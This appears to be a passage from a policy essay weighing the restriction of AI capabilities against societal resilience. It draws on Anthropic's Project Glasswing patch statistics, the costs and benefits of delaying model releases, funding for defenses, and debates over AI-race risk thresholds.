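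Small changes in the buffer before attackers get a capability can matter a great deal. Suppose repairs take 243 days on average and each open flaw has the same chance of repair every day. After a ten-month buffer, 29% of the flaws would still be open, compared with 42% after seven months and about 60% after four. If nobody started work until two months into a four-month buffer, 78% would still be open at the end of it.

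Declining defenses can also use up the buffer. In the earlier example, a 40% fall in defensive capacity had the same effect as about six months of AI progress at the slower doubling rate, so it would cancel almost all the benefit of a six-month delay. A government that delays dangerous models while cutting defensive capacity may therefore end up no safer than before.

### What Project Glasswing fixed

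Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the best test so far of whether defenders can use a buffer. It began on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Mythos Preview so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Value the Markets' *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* puts the company's commitment at up to $100 million in credits for using the model and about $4 million for the security of open-source software, much of which is maintained by volunteers.

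On June 9, nine weeks after the launch, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. According to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, safeguards would send some requests to a weaker model. Public counts of what defenders had fixed by then cover only open-source software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) and a message by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* give the last known counts from before the release, for May 22. The dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026) gives the counts for November.

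| Open-source flaws | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws that AI found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of those, known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Of those, not known to have a patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Less than three weeks before the public release, maintainers had patched about 6% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. They had patched 75 (14%) of the 530 it classed as high or critical severity. One reason was that, by convention, maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, so on June 9 they still had time left on anything they had learned of after March 11. Anthropic also thought it had undercounted the patches, and it acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked it to report flaws more slowly.

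Companies that repaired their own software did much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker, publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These companies had paid staff and didn't need to wait for volunteers to answer emails.

Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the public count leaves out fixes that partners made in their own products. Partners reported finding more than ten thousand serious flaws by May, so these fixes could be most of the project's benefit, but outsiders can't check this. The security writer Bruce Schneier objected at the time in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had a patch and that the company was asking people to trust it.

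Between May and November, Anthropic reported about 21 open-source flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. The number of reported flaws without a known patch roughly tripled. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 217 fixes, 15 of them since early September, by counting entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic's broader total of 629 includes every reported flaw for which it knows of a released fix. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, gives the dashboard's September total as 421, so by the broader measure repairs continued slowly, with another 208 in about two months. VulnCheck, where Garrity works, sells vulnerability data and has some interest in finding Anthropic's results unimpressive.

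An unpatched flaw isn't always dangerous. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports didn't describe vulnerabilities. Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly numbered flaws that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic, perhaps because patches arrived in time or because attackers had easier ways in.

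Keeping a flaw secret offers limited protection. In 18 cases, maintainers had patched a flaw before Anthropic reported it, which suggests that others who look for flaws, including attackers, can find the same ones.

As in the British code review, AI produced findings faster than people could check them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company's attempt to get around its shortage of reviewers by sending the model's reports to projects that sign up, without a person checking them first. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, the service is for projects that can already keep up with serious reports. The service may help those projects a lot, but overloaded projects still need people.

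Hospitals, power companies and water utilities mostly joined Project Glasswing late. Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing* summarizes Anthropic's June announcement that about 150 more organizations would join, with a focus on sectors including power, water and health care. These organizations had only days or weeks before the public release, if any time at all. Glasswing supports the case for staged release because some defenders used the time well, but it also shows that a short delay does little for defenders who can't act quickly.

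### When restriction is the better choice

Restricting AI capabilities can protect people who do nothing to protect themselves. If a developer holds back a dangerous model, even the smallest water utility benefits without hiring anyone or knowing about the decision. That is a big advantage when defenses are as uneven as they are in cybersecurity.

But restriction also depends on its weakest link, because one developer that openly releases a comparable model can undo the caution of all the others. The best time to restrict a capability is therefore soon after it appears, when only three or four companies can build such a model. Persuading them to wait is far easier than securing every hospital in the world, but restriction looks much less attractive once fifty companies can build one.

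AISI notes that open release is permanent, so a developer who waits can still choose whether to release. Suppose that holding back a model for six months costs society $10 billion in lost benefits, and that the model has a 1% chance of enabling a $2 trillion disaster. If six months of testing and preparation would prevent three quarters of such disasters, waiting avoids an expected loss of $15 billion and is worth the cost. If it would prevent only a quarter of them, waiting avoids an expected loss of $5 billion, which is less than the cost.

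Restriction also makes more sense when nobody could repair the harm. The remedies that Bernardi and colleagues propose, such as compensation and spare equipment, would do little against an AI system that had gained lasting power or a fast-spreading disease with no treatment. Toner explicitly excludes AI takeover from the argument for adaptation, because people have long experience of adapting to new weapons but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. Toner also doubts that buffers would be enough if several new threats arrived within a few years.

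Developers can restrict access by user as well as by date. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic merged Glasswing and a program for security professionals into three tiers of access in October 2026. With tiers, a developer can give a power company a capability while withholding it from anonymous users. Tiers also give the developer a lot of influence over who can defend themselves well.

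### Who pays, and who gains power?

Somebody has to pay for resilience, even if it "does not impose costs on AI companies", which Kapoor and Narayanan count in its favor. If a hospital hires security staff because criminals have better AI, patients or taxpayers pay, while the developer keeps the income from the model. Glasswing's $4 million for open-source security would come to about $5,900 for each of the 680 projects that had received reports by November, which wouldn't pay for much of a programmer's time.

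The *International AI Safety Report 2026* argues that developers bear only part of the cost of the risks they create, and that the benefits of resilience are spread so widely that no single organization has enough reason to pay for it. It lists ways to change this, including liability for harm, insurance, tax credits and government promises to buy defensive products. A government could charge developers a fee based on how capable their models are and spend the money on defenses for hospitals and water utilities. However, developers would probably pass some of the fee on to their customers, and foreign developers might not pay it.

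A stronger government can also abuse its strength. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that systems that help officials understand large amounts of data and respond to an emergency could also enable surveillance and social control. Restricting AI capabilities carries this danger too. As the computing power needed for a dangerous model falls, a government trying to control that capability has to watch more people, and Toner expects this monitoring to become more invasive and less effective.

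The danger depends on how much power a defense gives the government over its citizens. A stockpile of masks, a spare transformer or a manual shutoff valve gives officials hardly any, while a system that reads private messages for signs of an attack gives them a great deal. DNA screening falls somewhere in between, since it requires customer records but covers only a small number of unusual purchases. It would be sensible to fund the low-risk defenses first and to require court approval, outside audits and expiry dates for the others. These checks depend on courts and auditors, which are themselves part of society's defenses and can also weaken.

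### Has the AI race weakened the thresholds?

Any balance between restriction and adaptation depends on how much risk people will accept. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies and safety organizations have taken over this decision, using a supposed arms race with China and speculative existential risks to justify lower safety standards. They focus mainly on military AI. They accuse the field of "safety revisionism", meaning that it keeps engineering terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" but weakens their meanings.

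For a historical comparison, they turn to Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the American atomic bomb project who later helped found the study of technological risk. Starr worked during a real arms race, yet he proposed limits for nuclear power based on risks the public already accepted in daily life. He set the upper limit at about 100 deaths a year per million people. He also held that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate the risk and society's representatives should decide whether to accept it.

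By that standard, the obvious problem with Glasswing is that Anthropic developed the model, chose who could use it, counted the repairs and decided when the public release was safe enough. Anthropic may have decided well, but no legislature had set the level of risk it was supposed to meet.

The claim that race rhetoric has lowered risk thresholds is harder to prove, because governments never agreed on a threshold for AI in general. The claim is stronger where AI enters a field that already has strict standards, such as weapons or power plants, and its supporters ask for an exception. Competition has also clearly affected company policy, as when Anthropic dropped its promise to meet its own risk limit regardless of what rivals did. But citing competitors isn't always a pretext. If a rival will release a similar model in four months, waiting a year gives defenders only about four months of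 protection.

AI has become much more capable since Khlaaf and Myers West wrote, but that doesn't resolve their concern about reliability. A model that is excellent at breaking into networks can still make mistakes when running one. If fear of falling behind leads a government to put unreliable AI in charge of its power grid, the AI race directly weakens the grid's defenses.

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), Brian Jackson of the think tank RAND uses the idea of a race to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Jackson argues that a country's success will depend on what remains of AI's benefits after accidents, misuse and disruption. Suppose one country gains 100 units a year from AI and loses 40 to such incidents. A more careful country starts two years later, gains the same 100 and loses only 20. Its total net benefit catches up eight years after the first country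 started, and it stays ahead from then on. This example leaves out any lasting advantage from being first, such as military power, which is what most worries people who talk about a race.

### Comparing the measures

*Societal resilience* is a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. Efforts to build resilience to AI risks are largely untested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little concrete evidence of which measures work, and most of its examples come from older, non-AI dangers. It also cites a survey in which confidence in handling an attack on critical infrastructure varied widely between regions. Protecting one service may not help if another that it depends on fails. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, airports reopened fairly quickly, but flight delays continued because road and rail problems kept airline workers from getting to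 work.

The table compares some specific measures. Where it gives no figure, the cost and speed are rough judgments.

| Measure | Cost | Speed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second login checks, no exposed login pages | Low | Days to weeks | The FortiGate attacker mostly failed against targets with basic protections |
| AI searches for software flaws | About £32 per finding in the British project, plus staff time | Days to find, weeks or months to fix | Strong for finding flaws, weak for reducing attacks |
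| Translating old code into safer programming languages | Unknown at large scale | Probably years | Could remove a whole class of flaws, but still at the research stage |
| Offline backups and manual controls | Moderate for each operator | Months | Long experience with ordinary failures, little with AI attacks |
| Mass vaccination | High | Three years in Russia | Strong for known diseases, none for a disease without a vaccine |
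| A limited delay before open release | Lost benefits and income | Immediate | AISI has measured the lag, but nobody has measured its effect on attacks |

Funding for this work is growing from a low base. Among the programs of 2026, Glasswing mostly pays for finding flaws, while Red Hat's Lightwell project focuses more on fixing them. Lightwell had dealt with 400 open-source flaws by October (Poireault, 2026, *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*). DARPA, the US military's research agency, is funding the translation of old code. Britain's AI Security Institute has awarded up to £4 million, in grants of up to £200,000 each, to projects that protect important social systems.

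The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion pledge is far larger, but AI resilience is only one of several causes it covers. For comparison, OpenAI's Stargate project involves pledges of $500 billion for computing infrastructure over four years. Glasswing's $100 million is 0.02% of that, and it consists of credits for Anthropic's own product, which presumably cost the company less than their stated value.

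For cyberattacks, the evidence favors spending most new money on basic protections and on people who can check and install fixes. Restriction deserves more weight for biological weapons and loss of control, where an outbreak or a takeover might be irreversible. A short delay is worthwhile in all three cases, provided somebody pays weak defenders to use the time.

A delay would do more if it ended when enough flaws had been patched instead of on a set date. But a developer that waited for maintainers to patch 90% of the flaws it had reported might wait a very long time, and downloadable models could catch up in the meantime. In November, maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported. It would be more practical to wait until most hospitals, power companies and water utilities had installed the most urgent patches for the software they depend on. Nobody can currently tell when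 that would be, because Anthropic's dashboard counts the patches maintainers have released, not how many computers have them installed.
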